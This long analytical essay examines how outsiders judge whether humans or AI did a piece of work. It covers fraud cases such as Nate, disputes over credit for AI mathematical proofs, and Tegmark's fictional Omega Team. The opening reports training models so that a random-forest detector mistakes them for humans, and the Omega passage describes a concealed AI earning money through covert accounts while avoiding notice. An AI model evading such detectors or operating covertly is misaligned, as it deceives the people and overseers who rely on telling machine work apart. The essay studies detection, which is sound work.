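L_choice is the error in predicting single choices. For each habit k, f_k is the model's value, μ_k is the human average and σ_k is the spread among people. The weight w_k sets how much each habit counts, and λ sets how much the whole penalty counts. If a model has just drawn from deck C and gives a 30% probability to drawing from it again, its tendency to repeat itself on that trial is 0.30. The training averages these values over the run and pushes the result towards the human average. This reduced the distance to 0.22.

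The two methods fooled the random forest to different degrees, depending on what it measured. These are the shares of runs that it took for human, averaged over the five models:

| What the test measured | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and habits |
|---|---|---|
| The habits used in training | 42% | 66% |
| Other habits in the same task | 34% | 39% |
| Habits in a different task | 17% | 20% |

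The largest model did best, passing for human in 90.5% of runs when the test measured the habits it had trained on. On a different task, the advantage of the second method almost disappeared, and the models did no better than the ordinary agents. Training can thus remove the marks that a developer knows about but leave others in place. However, these figures come from a random forest that had never seen runs by the trained models. A detector trained on such runs might have identified more of them.

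Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that sells ways to verify that a user is human and would benefit if process measures were hard to fake. This is a reason to want independent replication, though their finding that training can defeat the test runs against the company's interest. All their human participants also came from a single recruitment service.

The researchers trained machines to behave like people but did not ask people to behave like machines, which is a more serious limitation for someone who suspects a hidden team. Some human habits would be easy to hide. A person who writes down a list of digits can recall the middle as well as the ends, and software can tidy up his clicks. It is unclear whether he could also hide how he reacts to losing at cards.

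### Telling a machine from a composite

All of these experiments compared people with machines. A Turing test has one of each, and the random forest had to classify every run as human or machine. A company that hides people is more likely to be using a combination of people and machines, and neither label would be correct for that.

Suppose the customer at the text window asks the service to play a hundred rounds of the gambling task. The company can have its machine play the game and its people answer the difficult tax questions. The test would then correctly show that a machine had played, but the customer would learn nothing about who answers the tax questions. Block's example of Jones, who relayed moves between two grandmasters, raises a similar problem, because an analysis of the moves would identify the grandmasters' style but would not detect Jones.

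People who help with the task itself can be almost as hard to detect. Suppose a machine repeats its last choice of deck 60% of the time and people do so 30% of the time. If people make one choice in ten, the combined rate is 57%. Over ten trials, the machine's rate would vary by about 16 percentage points by chance, enough to hide the three-point difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the customer would need about 2,000 choices. She would also need to know how the machine behaves without help, but she has only seen it through the company's window.

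It is also unclear how to classify an output that people and a machine produced together, since the machine could have contributed in many ways and "person or machine?" allows only two answers. Chang's 2026 work on tracing AI's role examines what the AI contributed in such cases. The finished product is poor evidence of this, because a person might write a page and have an AI correct it, or an AI might write the page and a person correct it, and the final versions could be identical. Drafts would distinguish the two cases, but even a complete set would not show whether the person got the central idea from an earlier conversation with the AI.

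One way to estimate a contribution is to remove the contributor and see what changes. Friedel's experiment with Fritz was a rough attempt at this, but it used the wrong machine. A much better test would have been to run Deep Blue itself on the positions from the second game, with nobody near it. If it had repeatedly failed to find the two suspicious moves when given the same time, Kasparov would have had a serious case. If it had found them, that would have shown that it could play them without help, but not that it had done so during the game. Kasparov seems to have understood this difficulty. In the report *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, he said, "There's probably no way to prove that Deep Blue is making this move".

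## How hidden workers in supposed AI services were found

Kasparov never got proof either way about whether people had helped Deep Blue, but outsiders did discover that people were doing the work of some more recent products that were supposed to be automated. With other products, an accusation of hidden people spread widely and was then discredited. Anyone who uses Bayes' rule to judge whether people are behind a text window needs prior odds, and these cases are among the few facts that help set them.

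### The shopping app Nate

Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on retailers' websites. When a shopper tapped "buy" on a pair of trainers, for example, the AI was meant to choose the size, enter the address and card details and confirm the order, for a $1 fee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that the founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by lying to investors about this AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced criminal charges the same week (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, 2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025), so the account that follows is the government's side of a disputed case.

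| When | What investors heard | What the SEC alleges |
|---|---|---|
| First fundraising round, 2019–20 | An order takes 10 seconds on average | Contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, entered orders by hand, which took much longer |
| February 2020 | 93% to 97% of orders succeed without a person, and over 99% on the most popular sites | People completed virtually all orders |
| Second round, early 2021 | Neural networks use websites "in the same way consumers do" | An employee told Saniger in June that the automation rate was "essentially zero" |

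The investor who received the figure of 93% to 97% had sensibly asked how often a person needed to get involved. One of the investor's employees had also tried the app and bought something with it. But a successful purchase was about as probable with a worker in the Philippines as with a working AI, so it was little evidence for either.

Saniger allegedly had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders they placed later. An investor on the list who tried the app privately would have learned no more than at the demonstration.

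Ordinary customers had a better clue in the timing of their orders. Morris (2022), in *‘AI’ Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors*, reported for the news site The Information that the shopping startup Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the shopper tapped the button. A shopper could have noticed the delay from the time on the retailer's confirmation email, but might have blamed it on a software fault. The goods would have been the same whether software or a person had placed the order.

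Another clue came in October 2021, when a natural disaster in the Philippines left Nate with a backlog of purchases. According to the indictment, quoted in *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (PhilSTAR Life, 2025), Saniger then had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. A disaster at a distant call centre would be unlikely to slow down software, so a customer who had connected the slowdown to the disaster would have had strong evidence of hidden people. The SEC traces Nate's collapse to Morris's article, which appeared in June 2022, about eight months after the disaster. These dates don't really support the claim in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) that the disaster caused the deception to unravel. Morris's sources for the hidden workers were two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices.

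From the autumn of 2021, Nate completed a significant share of orders with bots, simple programs that worked only on websites they had been prepared for. Saniger had mocked such bots in his pitch to investors, saying they crashed whenever a shop added a product. So an observer in 2022 could have shown that software was placing many of the orders, but would have been wrong to conclude that the software was the AI Nate advertised.

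The case also suggests that a hidden team is easier to keep secret than one might expect. An earlier calculation assumed that each worker has a 1% chance per year of revealing the team. Prosecutors say Nate used hundreds of contractors. If there were 300 of them for the two years between the app's public launch and Morris's article, the chance of no leak would have been 0.99^600, or about 1 in 400. Nate may have been lucky, but more likely 1% is too high for workers like these. The contractors knew they were typing in orders, but they may not have known what investors were hearing. Most of Nate's employees didn't know the automation rate, because Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it and called the figures a "trade secret".

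### Amazon's Just Walk Out

In shops that use Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want, leave, and receive a receipt afterwards. The system uses cameras and sensors to identify who took what. In April 2024, a claim by the news site Gizmodo went viral. It said the system had relied on more than 1,000 people in India to watch and label videos.

Amazon denied that the system depended on reviewers "watching from afar". It said its staff labelled shopping data to improve the software and did not watch live video to produce receipts. But Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge, told Axios for *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) that in "a small percentage of cases" a team of "way less than 1,000" people helped to make sure the automatically generated receipts were accurate.

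Amazon thus denied having remote cashiers but confirmed that people checked some of the system's work. Whether they watched live makes little difference here, because the service's output is the receipt, and someone who corrects it from a recording before it goes out contributes to it as much as someone who watches the customer shop. For those corrected receipts, Just Walk Out was a composite of software and people.

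The dispute is about how many human reviews there were. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats The Information's figures of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board, so DeepLearning.AI had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Jenkins spoke nearly two years after mid-2022 and gave no percentage, so he and The Information could both be right. Some of the 700 reviews may also have served only to train the software.

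Shoppers could not have told from a receipt how much of the work people were doing. According to RetailWire's *Amazon Just Walk Out*, the reliance on reviewers often delayed receipts, and shoppers could at least see that delay. But Amazon also said it was developing new computing equipment and algorithms for "faster and more reliable receipts", which suggests that the technology also caused some of the delay. Amazon announced in January 2026 that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops, but by then the system was running in more than 360 shops belonging to other companies. That growth would make sense if the software now needed less human help, but also if that help was cheap.

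### Humanoid robots

A person can secretly operate a robot from inside its body or by remote control. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Some people became suspicious because the conversation was so natural, and one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. A few days later Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the event, that Tesla staff had remotely controlled some of the robots' abilities.

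When the Chinese carmaker Xpeng showed its humanoid robot, IRON, in November 2025, it walked so smoothly that people online suspected there was a person in a suit. A smoother walk would only have increased the suspicion, so Xpeng cut open the covering on one of the robot's legs to show the machinery underneath. This was a good answer to that suspicion, but it didn't rule out the Tesla arrangement, because a person in another room can still operate a robot full of motors.

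### Builder.ai and GPT-3

Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed company, sold websites and mobile apps that it built with the help of an AI called Natasha. When it went bankrupt in 2025, news outlets around the world reported that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India. TechSpot's *Builder.ai collapses after revelation that its "AI" was hundreds of engineers*, a typical example, claims that engineers coded projects by hand and were told to imitate AI-generated responses. It cites documents and employees' accounts that it says Bloomberg reviewed.

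In his newsletter, the software writer Gergely Orosz repeated the story that Builder.ai had used 700 engineers to fake its AI. He withdrew it a week later in *The Pulse #137* (2025), after talking to former engineers at the company. His fuller account, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, says that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of the language models GPT and Claude. The company separately used 500 to 1,000 developers from outsourcing firms to build apps for clients, and he thinks the 700 figure probably came from them. The Financial Times traced the viral version to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting.

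Builder.ai made little secret of its outsourced developers. In its 2021 marketing, it had Natasha tell customers that "me and my network of geeks" would build their app. Orosz's sources deny only that people posed as the AI. They have a reason to deny it, since they worry about their careers, but they also gave him details that someone posing as the AI would not need, such as the tests they ran to choose between language models. TechSpot quotes a former engineer in Bangalore who recalled an order to "never mention our location or use Indian English phrases", but this doesn't contradict them. The order seems to fit people posing as developers in London better than people posing as a machine.

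Orosz also tried to design the fraud as a thought experiment set in 2024. A developer writing the requested code by hand might need 10 to 30 minutes, and customers would soon become suspicious. The company could offer a bonus for finishing within three minutes and let developers use any tools they liked. The developers would then paste the request into a language model, which the company could do itself without paying 700 salaries.

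This is a strong argument that no team was doing everything by hand, though it would not rule out people who repaired the model's mistakes. Timing can also mislead. The real Natasha took several minutes to generate code, and a promotional video from April 2024 cut from the request to the finished result. A sceptical viewer would have wrongly concluded from the wait and the cut that people were writing the code.

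The story was easy to believe because Builder.ai did seem to have misled people about its sales. According to the Financial Times, the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. A company that inflates its sales may well lie about its technology too, so it was reasonable to become somewhat more suspicious of Natasha, but the accounts were no evidence for this particular lie.

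A 2022 article made a similar accusation about GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, suggesting that people were shaping its replies in real time. Its evidence included chatbot output to that effect. OpenAI did employ about 40 contractors to write and rank sample answers, which it used to train later versions of the model. The article mistook this work, or something like it, for live help, although the contractors' part was done before the model replied to users. OpenAI had also said in 2021 that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to have typed.

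A chatbot's confession that people write its replies is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of itself whether or not it is true. The confession may even be slight evidence against a hidden team, since workers hired to pass as a machine would presumably be told not to admit it, while a model without such orders might say anything. The Optimus robot's admission was true, but guests could not tell that from the words alone. It became convincing once people who knew how Tesla had run the event confirmed it.

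### What the cases imply about prior odds

No one in these cases exposed a hidden team by studying the finished product. Customers of Nate and Just Walk Out saw delays, but only people with inside knowledge could explain them, and the government's case against Saniger draws on internal messages. Insiders also cleared Builder.ai, and Xpeng settled its dispute by opening the machine. The Mechanical Turk largely fits this pattern. Robert Willis argued in print in 1821 that its cabinet had room for a hidden player, but the disclosure that a French magazine published in 1834 came from a former operator, Jacques Mouret. The last owner's son gave a detailed account after a fire destroyed the Turk in 1854.

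Outputs might still have exposed these teams, but each customer saw only her own orders. In late 2021, Nate offered new users $50 to spend, and people opened multiple accounts to collect it, which caused a surge of orders. The surge was a crude test of the company's capacity, but only someone with access to its internal data could see the whole result.

A larger problem is that the sample leaves out undiscovered teams. Suppose 2,000 companies sell AI services and reporters have exposed hidden workers at 10 of them. If reporters find half of all hidden teams, there are 20, and the rate is 1%. If they find one in twenty, there are 200, and the rate is 10%. Ten exposures are consistent with either rate, because the number exposed depends on both how many hidden teams exist and what fraction of them reporters find.

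The hidden teams that reporters and prosecutors find are probably also unusual. Nate had hundreds of contractors, tens of millions of dollars from investors and a failed business, all of which give people a reason to talk or investigate. Five employees who quietly fix the hardest 2% of a profitable service's answers would attract much less attention. The SEC's cases are also about lies to investors, so a company that deceived only its customers might never appear among them.

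Errors in the other direction are possible too. A count based on headlines would have wrongly included Builder.ai. A false claim about AI also does not imply that people are doing the work. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's survey of such cases, describes two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid penalties after the SEC found they had advertised AI abilities they lacked. The SEC did not accuse either of hiding a team. In older cases outside AI, the blood-testing company Theranos ran most of its samples on modified commercial machines, and the truck maker Nikola filmed a prototype rolling down a slope as if it were driving. An observer who has caught a company in a lie should therefore leave some probability that it is using ordinary software or another company's equipment, or that it has no working system.

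No single prior probability of hidden workers suits every service, but the cases suggest what should raise or lower it. Nate was a young company with few customers, and it promised something its engineers had not managed to build. For a company like that, a prior of one in five would not be too high. It should be far lower for a language model with hundreds of millions of users, or for one anybody can download and run offline. The prior should also depend on the date. In 2019, people were the obvious substitute for an AI that could not fill in a checkout form, but by 2024, as Orosz's thought experiment shows, a company that wanted to fake a code generator would have found it cheaper to use a real one.

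As machines improve, it becomes less likely that hidden workers do everything and relatively more likely that they step in occasionally. Just Walk Out is therefore probably a better model than Nate for what an observer should now suspect, but outsiders still don't know how much of its work people did, even after leaks, official denials and an interview with the man in charge.

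## Mathematical proofs credited to AI

A shopper who received the right trainers from Nate could not tell whether software or a contract worker had ordered them. Readers of a mathematical proof are in much the same position, although they can check the proof far more thoroughly than anyone can check a shopping app. Lean, the program that verified the solution to Erdős problem 728, checks whether each step of a proof written in its language follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. If every step passes, the statement is true as written in Lean, and people only have to confirm that it is the statement they meant to prove.

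As the Erdős case showed, confirming that a proof is correct gives no evidence of who found it. The difficulty of the theorem is better evidence. If a good university department could have proved it in a week, hidden mathematicians could realistically have produced the proof. But if nobody had managed to prove it in ninety years, a hidden mathematician would have had to make a career-defining discovery and let a company credit it to its software.

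### First Proof's first batch

Mathematicians had already proved everything in First Proof, the set of ten research questions on which Google ran Aletheia. Eleven of them posted the questions on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers, which came from their own unpublished research, encrypted until 14 February while anyone could try the questions with an AI. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that in the organisers' own trials AI produced a confident proof of every statement, but only those for the ninth and tenth problems were correct. These two may not both have been original, because a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed.

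OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the work was done with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI at first thought six of its proofs were probably correct, but later lowered the number to five.

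The suggested strategies are probably the most important of these contributions. A mathematician's judgement about which of several failed approaches deserves another try may be harder to make than the approach is to carry out. OpenAI was also still training the model during the week. According to James Lee, one of the company's researchers, it solved two problems at the start and at least three more as training continued, so the five proofs do not all come from the same version.

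Google, which reported up to six solutions, said that its approach had involved "absolutely no human intervention", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked Howlett how anyone can judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people are involved. Outsiders could not judge this for OpenAI's five proofs. The company published all ten attempts with an appendix of prompts, but it wrote those prompts to simulate what its staff had typed and did not publish the originals.

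Hidden mathematicians were also a more realistic possibility here than in most tests of AI. OpenAI remarked that a university department in the right fields could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week, about as long as everyone had. Between them, OpenAI and Google solved about eight problems, at least in part, while groups using public models solved three. Scientific American suggested better unreleased models, better software around the models and undisclosed human input as possible reasons for the gap.

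There is no sign that either company hid a team. OpenAI volunteered that its process was "not as clean as we would like", which a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI's proofs support only the modest claim that its model could produce about five correct proofs in a week when experts chose among its attempts and sometimes told it what to try again. Nobody knows how many it would have produced without the experts. Google's claim was stronger, but in February the organisers had no way to check it.

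### The second and third batches

For the next batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that they saw no other way to get "total clarity about prompts and human interaction". They accepted only publicly available models, or software built on such models that they could publish. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models. This excluded some of the strongest systems, including Aletheia.

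The organisers tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem with the same standard prompt. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times and have them check and improve one another's answers. A team mainly from ETH Zurich built ProofCouncil, and teams at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton built the other two. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers started each system on a fresh rented computer, gave it the ten problems and allowed it 24 hours without further interaction. They published the results, the logs and the harnesses' code.

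Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of these systems "near-guaranteed", but list it as "not verified" for the first batch. A small possibility of human involvement remains because the models ran on their owners' computers. OpenAI had supplied the standard prompt, so its staff could in principle have recognised the problems as they came in and answered them by hand.

The timing makes it very hard to believe that hidden people wrote the proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent 5.8 hours on the nine problems for which the organisers logged a time, or about 39 minutes each. The mathematicians who set the problems had taken anything from an afternoon to several months. OpenAI would have needed specialists in ten fields, from matroids to stochastic equations, ready to solve a new problem and write up the proof in well under an hour, yet it charged $117 in total. The mistakes also suggest a machine,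 because some solutions cited papers for results that those papers did not contain, which a specialist would be unlikely to do.

Thirty referees graded the solutions in early June. The solutions were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees did not know which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or fit only for rejection. The organisers counted the top two grades as passes. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives the top score as 6 out of 10, for ProofCouncil. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it as "six or seven".

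That score is already out of date. In October, the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems, again allowing 24 hours and no human input. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine, two more than in June, which implies a June score of seven. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that ProofCouncil by then mainly relied on, solved seven by itself.

| | First batch (February) | Second batch (June) | Third batch (October) |
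|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human help during the run | Against the rules, but unverified | Almost certainly none | Almost certainly none |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Highest score by one entrant | 6 of 10, one of them disputed | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

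The scores are not strictly comparable, because the problems differed and the best systems in February were not available to the public. The later batches provide much clearer evidence, since in June a system that anyone could rent or download proved six or seven of ten new research results without human help.

This still leaves open where the ideas came from. Richard Schwartz, who set the second problem in the June batch, had recently proved a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost fifty years. His problem was a variant of that conjecture in a different geometric setting. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Two of them reused his labels T, B, D and H without citing the paper. A system that had found the argument independently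 would be unlikely to choose the same four letters, so the output did reveal its source, at least to a reader who knew Schwartz's work.

On another problem, the referees thought it "reasonably likely" that two systems had taken their approach from earlier papers by the mathematician Turetsky, but they had no copied labels to prove it. A third problem, about an equation with random noise, had taken its authors four to five weeks to prove. One system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Such an approach is much better evidence of originality than a correct proof alone, although only people who know the literature can recognise it.

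### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a similar question about borrowed ideas arose over a far more famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a *singularity*, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that this can happen, and published a 166-page proof and a version checked by Lean.

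OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the work. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They decided to try a new model, still in training, on all the prize problems that remained open. They ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

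In about 50 hours, one group of nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with other groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it.

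People therefore steered the work, and the two sides disagree about how much that mattered. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told a rival mathematician that the model had needed "very little human input". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who discussed the result with him before its release, says this turned out to be untrue. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

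Both of them may be right. Choosing Navier–Stokes as the most promising problem and moving thousands of agents to it is a research director's work, and it can matter a great deal. But a director who doesn't know the field is unlikely to have supplied the key idea. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together, so the company is open about the human contribution.

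Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have benefited from unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, but neither side claims that mathematicians secretly wrote the agents' arguments. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent months on closely related problems with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and had put their drafts into Codex throughout. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 22 August they had a proof, verified in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had planned to write it up more elegantly, but when they learned that word of their progress had reached OpenAI, they published on 7 September, about twelve hours before the company's announcement.

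Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about it. He also asked whether the company had trained its model on their Codex sessions. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he did not initially get an answer and does not claim to know whether OpenAI used their data. The two sides also quarrelled over credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge "removed from authorship" and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. Bubeck denies ever trying to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and he has apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

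OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," Bubeck told reporters, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. But the company could not rule out "that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

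The pair's work could have influenced the proof in several ways, and the evidence for them differs:

| Possible influence | What the two sides say |
|---|---|
| A rumour that someone had solved such a problem | OpenAI confirms that this prompted its effort |
| Staff or agents reading the pair's drafts | OpenAI denies it, and Buckmaster does not claim to know |
| Training on data from the pair's use of Codex | OpenAI thinks it unlikely but cannot rule it out |

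On its own, the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to attempt a proof but none of the steps. It was also wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.

The proofs provide some evidence about the other two possibilities. Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Buckmaster found this suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else who was attempting the problem by adding a smooth outside force. However, both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the general strategy over several years. Agents that could search a copy of the internet might have found it there. OpenAI also says it gave every official version of the problem, including those with an outside force, to some group of agents. The similarity is therefore about as likely without a leak as with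 one, so it is only weak evidence of a leak.

The Euler results are slight evidence against a leak. The pair proved that the equations can break down with an outside force, while OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* proves that they can break down without one. If the model had learned the pair's proof, it would probably have produced a result closer to theirs.

The pair's data could have entered the new model's training, if OpenAI's rules allowed it. They had their verified proof six days before OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and the company switched to a further-trained version during the effort. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, explains that the company does not train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. TNW suggests that it would help to know which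 products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The logs could show whether an agent had read the drafts, but not what the model had learned before the agents started.

A supervised repeat of the run would have the same weakness. Finding the proof again with nobody steering would show that the model did not need live help, but a model that had learned from the drafts could do this too. A better test would be to train a second model the same way without the pair's data and see whether it also found the proof. Only OpenAI could do this, and it would probably be very expensive.

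TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, which appeared before OpenAI released its own proof, correctly predicted that a release would narrow the dispute over credit to where the ideas came from. Anyone can now check the mathematics, but outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's word for the source of the ideas.

Even if the model did learn from the pair's drafts, its achievement would be remarkable. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler result and an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations. The agents would still have had to get from there to the full problem, which nobody had solved, and they took less than four days. The case therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's system, with some steering and a great deal of earlier human work to build on, could finish one of the hardest problems in mathematics. It probably could have done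 so even if the pair had never used Codex, but this is unproven.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

In October, OpenAI released another 372 mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but someone who saw only the published papers might think the system usually succeeds.

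Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. People have to check that the statements in Lean match the original problems, and a few days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that they did. The rest of the checking is easy to automate. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the formal proofs and checked them for consistency without understanding any of them.

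Provenance was much harder to check. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The other 362 came with neither, so even an expert in the field could not tell whether somebody had simply pasted in the problem or had suggested how to solve it. People probably gave little help with most of them, since coaching a model through 4,000 research problems would take a large staff of mathematicians. But they could have coached it through the few most important ones, which people are most likely to cite as evidence of its ability.

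### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which had been open for over 160 years, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. McBurnett reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, although nobody had read it through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that mathematicians did not yet know why the theorem was true.

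That same month, Alessandro Masullo published a 940-page proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Everyone knew who had written Masullo's incorrect proof, but only Alpöge could say in any detail who had contributed what to Alpöge's correct one.

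A machine must have written most of the proof's 17 million lines, because one person writing a thousand lines a day would have needed more than 46 years. But the proof's length doesn't show who had the important ideas. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, so most of the original was unnecessary. The decisive ideas might take up only a few pages, and either Alpöge or Claude could have thought of them.

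The main evidence for Claude's contribution is Alpöge's own account, which says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that Claude did most of the work at the end, but it is much weaker evidence about the beginning, when someone had to choose an approach. Alpöge may have mixed motives. He works for Anthropic, which benefits if people credit Claude, but as a mathematician he would gain a great deal from taking the credit himself. His willingness to share it makes his account more believable. Even so, someone who works closely with a person or a machine may honestly misremember which of them first had an idea, so a full record of his sessions with Claude would be better evidence.

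The division of labour also matters for prizes. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the Clay Institute, which offered $1 million for this problem too, has not decided whether to award it, because the rules were written before anyone expected AI to play such a part.

The proof shows that an expert mathematician and an unreleased version of Claude could together solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It does not show that Claude could have solved it alone, or that a less expert user could have solved it with Claude's help. Anthropic could test whether Claude needed Alpöge by giving the same version the problem without him. It would have to use a copy saved before the proof came out and keep it off the internet, because the proof and several explanations of it are now public, and newer models may learn from them.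 If that copy found a proof, Alpöge's help was not essential. If it failed repeatedly with as much computing time as he used, his part in the discovery was probably larger than his modest account suggests.

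## Inferring an undisclosed AI from what an organisation produces

Alpöge said publicly that Claude had helped him. If he had published the proof under his own name alone, readers would have had to infer from its 17 million lines that a machine was involved. An organisation can conceal its use of AI in the same way, by not announcing it and crediting its products to its employees. If an outsider suspects this, the innocent explanation is that a large or talented staff made the products.

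### The Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a fictional case. The Omega Team, a small group inside a company, secretly builds a powerful AI called Prometheus and needs to make money from it without anyone noticing. The team starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a real website named after the chess machine, where companies pay people for small online jobs such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus writes programs that can do about half of the kinds of job on offer. The team runs these programs through thousands of accounts under invented names, and limits its earnings to about a million dollars a day because more would attract attention. Later it sells animated films, and then new technology, through companies that look ordinary.

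The films are more revealing than the small online jobs, because an outsider can estimate how many people it takes to make them. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of the companies has 50 known employees and releases a film every week, and that such a film normally takes 300 person-years. A year's films would take 52 × 300 = 15,600 person-years, which is 312 times what the known staff could supply.

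The company could have hired contractors or built up a stock of films before it opened. But 15,000 contractors would be hard to keep secret, and a stock of 100 films would run out in two years. A film that deals in detail with something that happened last month also couldn't have come from that stock.

Since Tegmark wrote, publicly available AI has also become a much more likely explanation for high output. If public tools made each animator ten times as productive, the organisation would still need about 31 times its known staff, but the tools would fully explain a gap of ten times or less. High output per employee is therefore much weaker evidence of an undisclosed AI than it was in 2017.

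A wide range of products is good evidence of an undisclosed AI if the fields have little in common. A studio with good animators might also make good computer games, but it would need an entirely different staff to design batteries. A conglomerate has such staffs, so the evidence is stronger when an organisation does good work in fields where it employs no experts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have been a striking example if the company had credited it to its staff alone. The Omega Team avoids suspicion by selling each kind of product through a different company, so an outsider would notice the odd range only after discovering that the companies share an owner.

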